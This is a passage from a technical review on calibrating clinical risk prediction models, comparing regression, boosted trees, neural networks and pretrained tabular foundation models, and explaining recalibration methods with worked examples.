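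Focal loss gives a calibration slope of about 2.7, meaning that the true log-odds are about 2.7 times the predicted ones across the whole range. This could roughly cancel severe overfitting that would otherwise leave a slope near 0.4. With milder overfitting, the model would be underconfident, and its average predicted risk for a rare outcome would be far too high. Focal loss may therefore help a badly overconfident image classifier even though it makes the predicted risks of a modestly overfitted clinical model inaccurate.

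### Mixup and synthetic patients

Mixup trains a network on blends of two patients. Blending 70% of an 80-year-old who died with 30% of a 60-year-old who survived gives a 74-year-old with an outcome of 0.7. Unlike SMOTE, mixup keeps the average outcome the same, and the intermediate outcomes discourage extreme predictions. But it assumes that risk changes linearly between any two patients, and it produces fractional values for yes-or-no variables, such as 0.7 for diabetes.

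Some modellers train a program on their patients to generate as many synthetic patients as they want. These add no new information about the outcome, and they can make chance patterns look well established. If five of the six patients on a rare drug died, the 95% interval for their death rate would run from about 36% to nearly 100%. If a generator copied this pattern into a table ten times as large, there would be about 50 deaths among 60 patients, and the interval would shrink to roughly 70% to 90%. A penalty would also lose most of its effect, as in the last row of the ridge table, where ten times as many patients raised the weight from 0.90 to 1.31.

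In *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology*, Collins, Chester-Jones and colleagues (2025) warn against SMOTE, which creates synthetic patients, and similar methods because they distort the data. Synthetic patients can help if they carry information from outside the sample or deliberately weaken its patterns. Firth's half-patients weaken the patterns by adding equal amounts of both outcomes to each combination of predictor values.

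### Tests of neural regularisers on tables

*Well-tuned Simple Nets Excel on Tabular Datasets* (2021) compared a plain network with versions that each used one method and with a "cocktail", the best combination of methods found by a search for each dataset. The table shows how the scores changed on eight of the paper's datasets.

| Method | Score rose | Score fell | Median change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
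| Weight decay | 4 | 4 | 0.0 |
| Dropout | 6 | 2 | +0.5 |
| Mixup | 7 | 0 | +1.2 |
| Cocktail | 7 | 1 | +4.6 |

No single method was consistently sufficient, and the best combination differed between datasets. The scores measure how well the networks choose the right class, not whether their probabilities improved. A sample with 30 events is also too small to distinguish between many combinations.

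Newer networks for tabular data rely less on such a search. RealMLP is a plain network whose developers chose its default settings using many other datasets, much like fixing a ridge penalty in advance. TabM averages the predictions of many networks that share most of their weights. Both appear in TabArena, a public benchmark for tabular models. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by Prior Labs, ranks the company's own latest pretrained network above all other models there, including tuned and averaged ones. A pretrained network avoids most of the choices in this section because it does not fit its weights to the study's patients. However, for yes-or-no outcomes TabArena ranks models by AUC, so a high rank does not guarantee accurate predicted risks.

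## Do neural networks beat simpler models on small patient tables?

Neural networks trained from random weights rarely beat regression or boosted trees on a few hundred or a few thousand patients, and they sometimes fail badly. Networks pretrained on millions of simulated tables do much better. They usually rank patients about as well as the best boosted trees, and with a few hundred patients their predicted risks tend to be less extreme than those of logistic regression. This advantage shrinks as the sample grows. In a comparison against known true risks, no method gave reliably calibrated predictions for most outcomes, even with 3,000 patients.

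### Networks trained from scratch

In 2019 Christodoulou and colleagues published a systematic review comparing machine learning with logistic regression for clinical prediction. Ebrahim notes that it found no performance benefit from machine learning. But an average over many studies can hide the problems where flexible models help, those with curved effects or interactions and enough patients for a model to learn them. In Silvey and Liu's large datasets, for example, XGBoost ranked patients better on average than logistic regression. The review also predates the pretrained networks that researchers now use.

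Fridgeirsson, Sontag and Rijnbeek (2023), in *Attention-based neural networks for clinical prediction modelling on electronic health records*, compared four neural networks with a lasso regression and XGBoost, using far more data than most hospitals have. The data came from Dutch general practice records, with about 2,000 candidate predictors for each outcome. The table shows the AUCs of the two best networks. One is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. The other, SARD, is the same transformer, first trained to reproduce the lasso's predictions and then trained further on the outcomes.

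| Outcome | Visits or patients | With the outcome | Lasso | XGBoost | Transformer | SARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 3,836,184 | 36,952 | 0.920 | 0.938 | 0.941 | 0.945 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 206,995 | 20,202 | 0.670 | 0.675 | 0.671 | 0.681 |
| Dementia within 5 years | 287,208 | 4,674 | 0.875 | 0.872 | 0.870 | 0.874 |

SARD's lead over the lasso was largest for the outcome with the most events, and it disappeared for dementia, which had the fewest. The outcomes differ in other ways too, so the number of events may not fully explain this. The two transformers also had more information. Their input included the order of each patient's visits, while the input to the lasso and XGBoost showed only whether each code had appeared in the last 30, 180 or 365 days.

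Pretraining the transformer on the lasso's predictions improved it for all three outcomes. This works as a kind of regularisation, because the network starts from a sensible simple model instead of random weights.

The researchers had given the rare outcomes extra weight when training the networks, which made the predicted risks too high. They therefore recalibrated every model, including the lasso and XGBoost, using more than 1,000 events for each outcome. Most models were then well calibrated for most patients. Recalibration would be much less accurate in a study with 50 events.

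John, Kim and colleagues (2024) covered a much wider range of sample sizes in *Comparison of deep learning and conventional methods for disease onset prediction*. They predicted dementia, lung cancer and bipolar disorder with models developed in six databases and tested in eleven. The number of events ranged from 21 lung cancers in one New York medical centre's records to 306,923 dementia cases in a large American database. They compared lasso regression and XGBoost with a transformer and a ResNet, a deep network in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input.

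On held-out patients from the same database, the AUCs of the four methods did not differ significantly. When the models were tested in other databases, regression and XGBoost had higher AUCs than the networks. This difference came from models developed in the four smaller databases, which had between 21 and 3,094 events per outcome, and was not significant for models developed in the two largest. Because the tests compared ranks, they show which methods tended to do better but not by how much.

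A small test set can be misleading. One of the transformers had an AUC of 0.85 for lung cancer at a South Korean hospital, but the data there included only 41 cases, about ten of them in the test set, and the model did not perform well in the other databases. Some models had AUCs below 0.5 in other databases, meaning they ranked patients worse than chance. The researchers think overfitting was the likely cause.

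Calibration depended on the type of network. The ResNet had the largest average gap between predicted and observed risks, while the transformer did about as well overall as regression and XGBoost. Among models with an AUC of at least 0.7, calibration did not differ significantly between the four methods. This cutoff makes sense because a model can be well calibrated by predicting the event rate for every patient, but it also excludes networks that ranked patients poorly because they had too little data.

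John and colleagues trained each method on larger and larger subsets to see how performance grew with sample size. They reused the settings they had chosen for the full dataset, which was somewhat unfair to the networks because a small subset probably needs stronger regularisation. With enough data, the AUCs of all the methods converged.

Neural networks designed for tables can still do worse than simpler models on small datasets. Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction*, compared ten methods on eight datasets from a hospital in Jining, China, using repeated cross-validation. On one dataset, the network TabNet had an AUC of 0.35, compared with 0.83 for logistic regression and 0.88 for XGBoost. Its Brier score of 0.249 was about the same as that from giving every patient a 50% risk. On another dataset, a transformer for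 tables had an AUC of 0.68 and a Brier score of 0.247, compared with 0.79 and 0.192 for logistic regression. *An empirical study of machine learning robustness and scalability*, which used emergency and critical care data, also reports that TabNet did worse than tree ensembles and other networks.

### How a network learns from simulated tables

A tabular foundation model does its learning before it sees the study's patients. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* describes how TabPFN learned from millions of synthetic datasets. The training works like this:

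1. A program invents a random set of causes and effects and uses it to simulate a table of predictors and outcomes.
2. The network receives most of the rows with their outcomes and the remaining rows without them.
3. It predicts the missing outcomes, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to reduce the loss on those predictions.
4. The process repeats with new tables, and at the end the developers fix the weights.

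A modeller gives the finished network the study's table, including outcomes, and a new patient's predictor values. The network returns that patient's predicted risk without changing its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning because the table plays the same role as the text in a language model's prompt.

Pham, Nguyen Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction*, give the quantity that this training minimises:

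loss = average of −log q(y | x, D)

D is a simulated table, x holds the predictor values of a patient outside it, y is that patient's outcome, and q is the probability the network gives to that outcome. The loss is the usual cross-entropy, but it is computed on patients whose outcomes the network has not seen. An ordinary network can reduce its loss by memorising its training patients, whereas a foundation model that turned chance patterns into extreme risks would predict these unseen outcomes badly, so training discourages this.

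Suppose a table has three patients on a rare drug, all of whom survived. An unpenalised regression can push the predicted risk of death for the next patient on that drug towards 0%. Suppose also that in the simulated tables, the death rate on such a drug was equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Among the simulated tables in which three patients on the drug all survived, a fourth would die 20% of the time, so the network learns to predict 20% because that minimises the loss. If 30 patients had survived instead of three, the best prediction would be 3%.

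The simulated tables act as a prior, an assumption about likely risks that matters most when data are scarce. A ridge penalty is also a prior, but a foundation model uses millions of simulated tables with known answers, rather than the study's few patients, to learn how much to trust a small sample.

The design of the network can matter too. In TabPFN-3, which Prior Labs released in May 2026, the predicted risk is a weighted average of the outcomes in the study's table:

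risk = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

Each y is 1 for a patient who had the outcome and 0 for one who did not. The weights add up to 1 and are larger for patients the network treats as similar to the new one. To predict a risk of 99%, the network must put 99% of the weight on patients who had the outcome. TabPFN-3 also averages predictions from several differently prepared versions of the table, which removes some of the noise.

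None of this guarantees calibrated risks in a particular hospital, because the training makes predictions right only on average over the simulated tables. If the simulated drugs had an average death rate of 10% instead of 50%, the best prediction after three survivors could be about 8% instead of 20%. If the simulated tables differ from real clinical ones, for instance because outcomes in them are more common or easier to predict, the network's risks can be too high or too low.

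### A test against known true risks

A real patient's true risk is unknown, so studies of real patients have to judge calibration from outcomes, which are noisy. Ebrahim simulated patients instead and compared each prediction with the true risk. Ebrahim registered the protocol, including the rules for calling one model better than another, on 8 October 2026, before starting the main simulations.

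The study's core grid had 48 scenarios, each with eight predictors, one of which had no effect. The true risk followed one of four patterns: a plain logistic regression, smooth curved effects, interactions, or an asymmetric version of the logistic curve. Ebrahim combined each pattern with event rates of 3%, 10% and 30% and with development samples of 200, 500, 1,000 and 3,000 patients. Ten more scenarios, bringing the total to 58, added complications such as 22 useless predictors. A separate set of 1,000 designs used random settings, with 4 to 30 predictors, 150 to 4,000 patients and event rates from 2% to 40%.

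The comparison included TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2, three pretrained networks run with their default settings. The main comparator was FLIC, a version of Firth's regression that keeps the average predicted risk equal to the event rate.

With 200 patients and an event rate of 10%, FLIC was overconfident, with median calibration slopes between 0.72 and 0.75. TabICLv2 was less overconfident, with medians between 0.83 and 0.85. The slopes of Mitra-v2 and TabPFN-3.5 were closer to 1. TabPFN-3.5 tended to be slightly underconfident, with medians between 1.02 and 1.19 across samples of 200 and 500 patients. If a model's predictions are correct at a risk of 10%, a predicted risk of 40% corresponds to an actual risk of about 29% when the slope is 0.73, and about 44% when it is 1.1.

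Even so, under the registered rules, none of the networks had a clearly better slope than FLIC at an event rate of 10%, because the results varied too much between samples. The clear gains came with 200 patients and an event rate of 3% (about six events), where all three networks had slopes closer to 1 than FLIC did. TabPFN-3.5 also reduced the average error in predicted risks by 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points, a large improvement given that FLIC's average error in the simplest pattern was 1.9 points.

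In most other scenarios, the networks and FLIC counted as equivalent, meaning that the difference between them was probably within a margin fixed in advance. The margins were so wide that in 12 of the 48 core scenarios, even a model that predicted every patient's true risk would have counted only as equivalent to FLIC.

### Why 3,000 patients were often too few

Ebrahim also counted how often a single development sample produced a weakly calibrated model. Such a model had a slope between 0.9 and 1.1, an intercept between −0.1 and 0.1, and an average predicted risk within 1 percentage point of the truth (0.3 points at an event rate of 3%). The table shows the share of 3,000-patient samples that produced one.

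| Event rate | FLIC, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 35% to 50% | 1% to 3% |
| 10% | 63% to 78% | 8% to 13% |
| 30% | 75% to 83% | 29% to 39% |

The standard minimum sample sizes for these scenarios ranged from 323 to 1,845 patients, well below 3,000. But those minimums are set to give an average calibration slope of only about 0.9, which is at the edge of what Ebrahim accepted.

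Part of the problem is the small number of events. If the true event rate is 3%, a sample of 3,000 patients has 90 events on average, but in nearly a third of samples the count differs from 90 by more than nine, which moves the sample's event rate more than 0.3 percentage points from the true rate. A model whose average prediction matches the sample's event rate will then fail the standard, however good its weights are, and pretraining on simulated tables cannot prevent this.

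TabICLv2 performed poorly for a different reason. Its developers set its softmax temperature to 0.9, so it divides every logit by 0.9, which makes predictions more extreme. A perfectly calibrated model would have a calibration slope of 0.9 after this step. The step lowers a risk of 3% to 2.1% but leaves a risk of 50% unchanged. When the outcome is rare, most patients have low risks, so the average prediction also falls. With 3,000 patients and an event rate of 3%, TabICLv2's average predicted risk was more than 0.6 percentage points too low.

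The default temperature also explains why, at event rates of 3% and 10%, TabICLv2 met the standard less often with 3,000 patients than with 1,000. With less random variation in the larger samples, its slopes settled near 0.9, at the edge of the accepted range. When Ebrahim changed the temperature to 1.0 for samples of 3,000 patients with a 10% event rate, the share of models that met the standard for weak calibration rose from 8–13% to 62–71%. The temperature setting therefore affected calibration more than the choice between a pretrained network and regression did.

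### Results beyond the core scenarios

The pretrained networks compared more favourably in the 1,000 random designs. Ebrahim fitted a statistical model to the results to estimate where each method did better. Each network's estimated average error was more than 1 percentage point lower than FLIC's in 25% to 38% of the designs, mostly those with few patients and many predictors. No network's estimated average error was more than 1 percentage point higher than FLIC's in any design.

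Ebrahim had planned to check whether this statistical model could reproduce the results of the core grid. For the grid to count as representative, the two had to agree in at least 40 of the 48 scenarios, but they agreed in only 12 for TabPFN-3.5 and TabICLv2 and 15 for Mitra-v2. The random designs implied a larger advantage for the networks than the grid had shown with 200 patients, and small losses with 3,000, where the grid had shown none. Some of the disagreement may come from the statistical model, because allowing the effect of sample size to depend on the number of predictors raised the agreement to between 26 and 29 scenarios. The rest may come from the grid, which used eight predictors in all but the extra scenarios. Under the protocol, the general result is the one from the random designs.

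The networks probably did better partly because they were compared with FLIC. Firth's penalty shrinks weights only a little, so FLIC can overfit badly when it estimates 30 weights from a few dozen events. Removing most of the predictors first, or using a stronger penalty fixed in advance, might narrow the gap.

Ebrahim also simulated outcomes with one U-shaped effect and one interaction, using the predictor values of real patients from a stroke trial, a trauma trial and an intensive care database. FLIC cannot represent either effect, and its median slopes ranged from 0.40 to 0.97, depending on the data and the sample size. TabPFN-3.5's median slopes stayed between 0.97 and 1.08, and Mitra-v2's between 0.92 and 1.03. Even with 3,000 trauma patients, FLIC's slope was only 0.81 to 0.83, compared with 0.98 to 0.99 in the main simulation.

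With real outcomes, the pattern was similar when the event rate was the same in development and testing. For death within 14 days of a stroke, TabPFN-3.5's integrated calibration index was 0.024 lower than FLIC's with 200 patients, and the two were almost equal with 3,000. No model stayed well calibrated when the event rate changed between populations.

Ebrahim labels the results on real patients exploratory because several parts of the analysis departed from the protocol. The findings apply to these versions of the networks at their default settings. TabICLv2's developers recommend at least 300 patients, so its results with 200 are outside that range. Mitra-v2 ran only on tables that fitted in the memory of a small graphics card, and it received categories as plain numbers.

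### Pretrained networks on real patients

Most studies of pretrained networks on real patients have focused on ranking, and their results are mixed. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) lists 21 earlier clinical comparisons. TabPFN did best in seven, conventional machine learning did best in seven, and the result depended on the task in the other seven.

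Shaktah and colleagues benchmarked TabPFN-2.5 against twelve other methods on twelve clinical tasks. TabPFN's AUC was higher than that of the best other method on two tasks and lower on ten, but most of the differences were under 0.02. The best other method was a form of boosted trees on eleven tasks and a random forest on one.

This benchmark is a limited guide to small tables for two reasons. The researchers picked the best of the twelve methods for each task after seeing the results, which favours TabPFN's competitors because a modeller can't know beforehand which method will do best. The datasets were also fairly large, with 788 to 139,528 patients, and the researchers could not make full use of the largest ones with TabPFN.

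Wu and colleagues found TabPFN more consistently near the top, with the highest AUC on several datasets. On one, its AUC was 0.846, compared with 0.810 for CatBoost, another form of boosted trees. It also had the lowest Brier score on that dataset, 0.088 against 0.095, but better ranking of patients alone could produce that difference. On another dataset, TabPFN and plain logistic regression both had a Brier score of 0.192.

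A study of brain haemorrhage after stroke treatment shows that the choice of measure can change the winner. *Utilizing prior-data-fitted networks and in-context learning* reports results for patients in an external test group:

| Model | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 0.955 | 0.051 |
| Logistic regression | 0.949 | 0.053 |
| XGBoost | 0.931 | 0.047 |

XGBoost had the worst AUC but the best Brier score, which suggests its probabilities were better calibrated. TabPFN's lead over logistic regression was not statistically significant.

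Calibration results from surgery are mixed. Ebrahim cites a 2026 study by Varghese and colleagues as finding TabPFN well calibrated for predicting surgical risk. *Precision vs recall in surgical AI* (2026) tested TabPFN on six tasks with data from two medical centres, one with 67,134 patients and the other with 6,888. Its probabilities were reliable in tasks with more than 3,000 patients, but noticeably less so when fewer than 20% of patients had the outcome. Many clinical outcomes are rarer than that. In Ebrahim's simulations, however, TabPFN-3.5 was never worse than FLIC at an event rate of 3%, so the problem may not be specific to pretrained networks.

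The broadest evidence in favour of pretrained networks comes from outside medicine. *TabReliBench* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven tabular foundation models with XGBoost, the Bayesian tree ensemble BART, and the neural network RealMLP on 160 classification datasets, using at most 5,000 training rows per dataset. All eleven foundation models had better average ranks than every conventional method on accuracy and Brier score, and ten also did so on both measures of calibration error.

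The benchmark did not include logistic regression, which is often the strongest competitor when patients are few. Calibration was worse on datasets where similar rows often had different outcomes, with a correlation of 0.64 between this overlap and calibration error. Clinical tables usually have a lot of overlap, so this is a concern for medical use. Averaging more predictions from the same network improved the Brier score of all eleven models but improved one of the calibration measures for only five.

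### When each kind of model has the advantage

For a study with a few dozen events and many plausible predictors, a pretrained network is worth comparing with a penalised regression. It can represent curved effects and interactions without estimating all of their weights from the study's patients, and it is less likely to give extreme risks than Firth's logistic regression with intercept correction (FLIC). There is much less to gain from the network if a few well-chosen predictors have roughly straight-line effects. With several thousand patients, boosted trees are also competitive, and the differences in AUC are often too small to matter. The evidence for training a network from scratch is strongest when there are tens of thousands of events, or when the order of visits carries information that a table leaves out.

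Regression has practical advantages that AUC does not measure. A hospital can publish a regression model's weights as a formula, which another hospital can apply without any of the original data. A tabular foundation model needs the development patients' records, or a stored encoding of them, every time it makes a prediction, so sharing the model means sharing those records or the encoding.

Pretrained networks also take longer to run. With 3,000 development patients, FLIC took 0.07 seconds to fit and predict on Ebrahim's desktop computer, while TabPFN-3.5 took about a minute on a graphics card. In a small study, the difference hardly matters for a single prediction, but it adds up when a modeller has to repeat the fitting and prediction hundreds of times to check how stable the predicted risks are.

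### Networks pretrained on health records

Researchers can also pretrain a network on real health records instead of simulated tables. Models such as Med-BERT and BEHRT treat a patient's history as a sequence of diagnoses and other codes, much as a language model treats a sentence as a sequence of words. During pretraining, the network learns to predict hidden codes from the rest of the history, which requires no outcome labels. Researchers can then adapt the network to a particular outcome with a smaller set of labelled patients.

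Pretraining on health records could help with rare codes. If only three patients in a study take a certain drug, a network trained from scratch has no other information about that drug. A network pretrained on millions of records may have learned that the drug usually appears alongside heart failure, and can handle those three patients like others with that condition. TabPFN cannot learn this from simulated tables, because their columns have no medical meaning. John and colleagues consider pretraining on health records promising but did not test it.

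Pham and colleagues write that pretrained sequence models require large vocabularies of codes and strict standardisation, which makes them hard to move between institutions. They also cite a benchmark in which simpler methods remained highly competitive with these models. The simpler methods counted how often each group of related codes appeared in a patient's record and gave the counts to boosted trees or TabPFN.

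Pham and colleagues compared conventional models with tabular foundation models on small clinical datasets and large intensive care cohorts. Networks of the TabPFN type made good use of small samples. Problems appeared when the researchers used a common method for large cohorts, which gives the network only the patients most similar to the new one. If the health records have many irrelevant columns, these patients may have little in common medically with the new one, and if the outcome is rare, nearly all of them will be free of it. Learning which similarities matter for the outcome improved the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of how well a model finds rare cases, by up to 12% in relative terms when the outcome was extremely rare. A table of a few hundred patients avoids the problem because the network can process the whole table.

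Pretraining on health records does not by itself prevent overconfidence, because the final model is still fitted to the study's own small set of labels. Suppose a pretrained network summarises each patient in 500 numbers, and a team fits a logistic regression to those numbers using 100 labelled patients. The regression has more weights than patients, so it can almost certainly separate those who had the outcome from those who did not without error. It may still rank new patients well, but its predicted risks will be too extreme unless the team applies a strong penalty to the weights or recalibrates the model on other patients.

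## Can recalibration repair a finished model?

Recalibration can correct risks that are too high overall or too extreme, often with only one or two extra parameters. The modeller compares the finished model's probabilities with the outcomes of further patients and fits a function that turns each old risk into a new one. The model's weights stay the same, so the method works on any model, including a pretrained network. But if the modeller fits the function to too few patients, the new risks can be worse than the old ones.

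### The methods and their formulas

In the table, p is the risk that the model gives.

| Method | Formula | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept correction | logit(new risk) = a + logit(p) | 1 |
| Temperature scaling | logit(new risk) = logit(p) / T | 1 |
| Logistic recalibration (Platt scaling) | logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(p) | 2 |
| Beta calibration | logit(new risk) = a × log(p) − b × log(1 − p) + c | 3 |
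| Isotonic regression | new risk = a staircase that never falls as p rises | Not fixed, up to one step per patient |

Logistic recalibration uses the same equation that measures the calibration slope, so it corrects both the level and the spread of the risks. Intercept correction is the special case with b fixed at 1, and temperature scaling is the case with a fixed at 0 and b equal to 1/T. A temperature of 2 therefore multiplies every logit by 0.5. This would exactly repair the pneumonia model from the first section, because its slope was 0.5 and only the spread of its risks was wrong. A predicted risk of 90% would become 75%, and 10% would become 25%.

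Temperature scaling is less suitable when outcomes are rarer than pneumonia was in that example, as most are. It cannot change a predicted risk of 50%, and a temperature above 1 pulls every other risk towards 50%. At a temperature of 2, a predicted 3% becomes 15%. Ebrahim found that, at an event rate of 10%, switching the built-in temperature of two pretrained networks between 0.9 and 1.0 was enough to move the calibration intercept by about 0.2.

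### From raw output to corrected risk

Imagine testing a network on a very large number of new patients, who fall into four groups of equal size. Their actual risks follow this equation:

logit(actual risk) = −1 + 0.5 × logit(predicted risk)

The network is therefore overconfident, and the risks it predicts are also too high on average. The last three columns show the best result each method can achieve.

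| Raw logit | Predicted risk | Actual rate | Intercept correction | Temperature scaling | Logistic recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 10% | 4.7% |
| −2 | 12% | 12% | 3.7% | 25% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 27% | 22% | 50% | 27% |
| 2 | 88% | 50% | 67% | 75% | 50% |
| Average | 38% | 23% | 23% | 40% | 23% |

For a patient in the highest group, the network outputs a logit of 2, which is a risk of 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or 88%. Logistic recalibration changes the logit to −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0, a risk of 50%, which is correct. Dividing the original logit by the best temperature, about 1.85, gives a logit of 1.08 and a risk of 75%. The best intercept correction subtracts 1.27 from the original logit, which gives a logit of 0.73 and a risk of 67%.

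Temperature scaling leaves the average predicted risk at 40%, slightly further from the event rate than before. Intercept correction matches the average to the event rate but makes the lowest predicted risks even more extreme.

The choice of correction matters just as much for real models. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence* gives both corrections for a model that predicts whether stroke patients will be independent after six months. Intercept correction adds 0.869 to the logit, while logistic recalibration replaces the logit with 0.628 + 0.470 × logit. An original prediction of 12% becomes 24% after intercept correction and 42% after logistic recalibration. Only logistic recalibration passed a test of fit. For a model of survival after 100 days, the fitted slope was 0.975, so the two corrections were almost the same and changing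 the intercept was enough.

A model built on few patients usually needs its slope corrected as well as its intercept. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* explains that correcting the intercept alone is typically insufficient because such a model is probably overfitted. Intercept correction suits models developed on large samples and then used on patients with a different event rate. For example, Elayan, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)*, rebuilt a model of five-year mortality using 55,593 English patients. In patients diagnosed later, the calibration intercept was as high as 0.46, so a predicted risk of 20% corresponded to an actual risk of about 28%. Intercept correction generally brought this error close to zero.

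### More flexible curves

Beta calibration is the same as logistic recalibration when a equals b. Letting them differ allows it to stretch low and high risks by different amounts.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher prediction should never mean a lower risk. It sorts the patients by predicted risk and pools neighbours whose outcomes are in the wrong order. Suppose six patients, from the lowest prediction to the highest, have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, where 1 means the patient had the event. The second patient had the event and the next two did not, so the method pools these three and gives each a risk of 33%. The new risks are 0%, 33%, 33%, 33%, 100% and 100%. The 0% and 100% are the kind of extreme prediction that the modeller wanted to remove. The pooled patients are also tied, which can lower the AUC.

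Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing curve with the lowest Brier score on the patients used to fit it, so on those patients it never scores worse than logistic recalibration with a positive slope. Comparing the two methods on those patients is therefore unfair. *A TyG–UHR-based machine learning model for screening lean MAFLD*, a study of fatty liver disease in lean people, chose isotonic regression for its lower Brier score (0.094) in the recalibration sample. In separate patients the Brier score was 0.109, still far better than the 0.286 before recalibration, but the calibration slope was only 0.684 and the AUC had fallen from 0.826 to 0.810.

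*Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities* (2026) compared logistic recalibration with isotonic regression on three cancer survival models. Logistic recalibration improved the calibration of all three and did not change how they ranked patients. After isotonic regression, each model still failed a calibration test in four of five test sets, probably because the isotonic curve had overfitted.

### Held-out patients or cross-fitting

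Recalibrating a model on its own training patients does not help. An unpenalised logistic regression always has a calibration intercept of 0 and a calibration slope of 1 in those patients, so recalibration would change nothing. A network that has perfectly separated the training patients with the outcome from those without it would seem underconfident, and recalibration would make its predicted risks more extreme.

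The simplest solution is to hold some patients back, but a small dataset can hardly spare them. With 30 deaths among 1,000 patients, holding back a fifth leaves about 24 deaths for training and 6 for recalibration. Cross-fitting uses all 30 for both:

1. Split the patients into five parts.
2. Train the model on four parts and predict the fifth, until every patient has a prediction from a model that did not train on that patient.
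3. Fit the recalibration function to these predictions and the outcomes.
4. Train the final model on all the patients and apply the function to its predictions.

Ebrahim recalibrated boosted trees in this way. The correction is learned from five temporary models, so it may not suit the final one. Each temporary model is trained on only 80% of the patients and is usually a little more overfitted than the final model, so the correction tends to be slightly too strong. With a neural network, the correction may also fit poorly because retraining from another random start can change how extreme the predictions are.

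Cross-fitting also adds no new outcomes, so, like a penalty chosen by cross-validation, it cannot correct for a predictor that looks too strong by chance in the whole sample.

### How many patients recalibration takes

A rough calculation shows why small recalibration samples are risky. Suppose a model correctly gives every patient a 10% risk. If it is recalibrated on 100 patients, about 10 of whom have the outcome, the 95% interval for the fitted intercept is roughly ±0.65, so the correction could change the 10% to anything from 5% to 18%. With 500 patients, the range is 8% to 13%. Estimating the slope as well adds more error.

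To measure this trade-off, Ebrahim used the simulations with known true risks and recalibrated Firth's regression with intercept correction (FLIC) and three pretrained networks on 100 or 500 extra patients. Ebrahim calculated the integrated calibration index (ICI) from the true risks instead of the outcomes.

Recalibration produced large gains only where the original model was poor. For FLIC developed on 200 patients with an event rate of 3%, recalibration on 500 patients reduced the ICI from 0.0190 to 0.0084. The original model was fitted to about six events and the correction to about 15, so a large improvement is not surprising. The 500 patients were additional to the original 200, so the gain does not mean that a team with 700 patients should hold back 500 for recalibration.

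For models developed on 500 patients, recalibrating on another 500 left the ICI unchanged or slightly improved it, but recalibrating on only 100 made it worse with every method. At an event rate of 10%, logistic recalibration on 100 patients more than doubled the ICI of TabPFN-3.5, from 0.0153 to 0.0346. Isotonic regression was the worst method with both 100 and 500 recalibration patients.

Recalibration also harmed models developed on 3,000 patients. Logistic recalibration on 500 patients raised the ICI by 0.004 to 0.011 for FLIC and for two of the pretrained networks, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2. At an event rate of 10%, FLIC's ICI had been only 0.006 to 0.009 before recalibration. Recalibration replaced the original model's level and spread, which came from 3,000 patients, with estimates from 500.

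One way to try to avoid this harm is to recalibrate only when a statistical test detects miscalibration. Ebrahim tried this rule, with a second test afterwards to flag models that were still miscalibrated. About 87% of the flags were correct, but only about half of the recalibrated models that were not flagged were adequately calibrated, so passing the second test was weak evidence of good calibration.

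Recalibration helped much more when the event rate differed between development and use. In data from an international stroke trial, 80% of the British patients used for development were dead or dependent after six months, compared with 55% of patients in other countries. Every model predicted risks that were far too high for the other countries. Logistic recalibration on 500 local patients reduced the ICI from 0.20–0.22 to 0.014–0.023. In sepsis data where the event rate rose from 4.9% to 19%, the ICI fell from 0.12–0.14 to 0.025–0.033. Recalibration on 100 patients helped less. Ebrahim labels these real-data results exploratory.

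Ebrahim recommends logistic recalibration on at least 500 local patients if the model was developed on a small sample or in a different population, and leaving the model unchanged if it was developed on a large sample of the same population.

### Which method does best across many datasets?

The largest comparison also supports the simple formulas. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) tested dozens of recalibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments, each pairing one model with one dataset. It scored each method by how much it lowered the Brier score on test cases. A method that uses only the predicted risk cannot add ranking information, so any fall in the Brier score must come from better calibration.

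The table shows results for yes-or-no outcomes. A method's win rate is the share of competing methods it beat, and the researchers counted leaving the model alone as a method.

| Models | Experiments | Win rate of the best method | Win rate without recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, tree ensembles and older networks for tables | 832 | About 0.6 | About 0.5 |
| Newer networks for tables, including TabPFN | 314 | Above 0.7 | Below 0.5 |
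| Image networks | 13 | Above 0.8 | Below 0.2 |

Recalibration clearly helped image networks, but no method consistently improved the older models for tabular data. Many of its best-known successes come from image recognition, so they may not reliably indicate how well it works on tabular clinical data.

Logistic recalibration, with or without an added squared logit, and beta calibration did best on average. Methods that sort predictions into bins lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) but often made the Brier score worse. A variant of isotonic regression that joins the steps with sloping lines did better than the standard stepwise version. These averages cover datasets of many kinds and sizes, so they do not show how the methods perform with only a handful of events.

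The popular package scikit-learn can perform Platt scaling by applying the logistic formula to the probability p instead of its logit. This version changes risks even when they are already correct, and Berta and colleagues found that it made the older models for tables worse. It may explain why Platt scaling worsened calibration in *The crucial role of machine learning models in predicting current childhood asthma*, which set aside 1,638 of 9,360 patients for recalibration. The boosted trees were already well calibrated, with a slope of 0.973 and an intercept of −0.028, so recalibrating their logits should have changed little. But Platt scaling raised the ECE from 0.0145 to 0.0238, while isotonic regression lowered it to 0.0123.

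### A repaired model in a hospital

Liou, Scott and colleagues (2024) recalibrated a random forest that hospitals in New York were already using to find malnourished patients (*Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*). They had far more data than most teams, with 49,652 patients for recalibration and 17,278 later patients for testing. The average gap between predicted and actual risk was 19 percentage points before recalibration, 4 after intercept correction and 1 after logistic recalibration.

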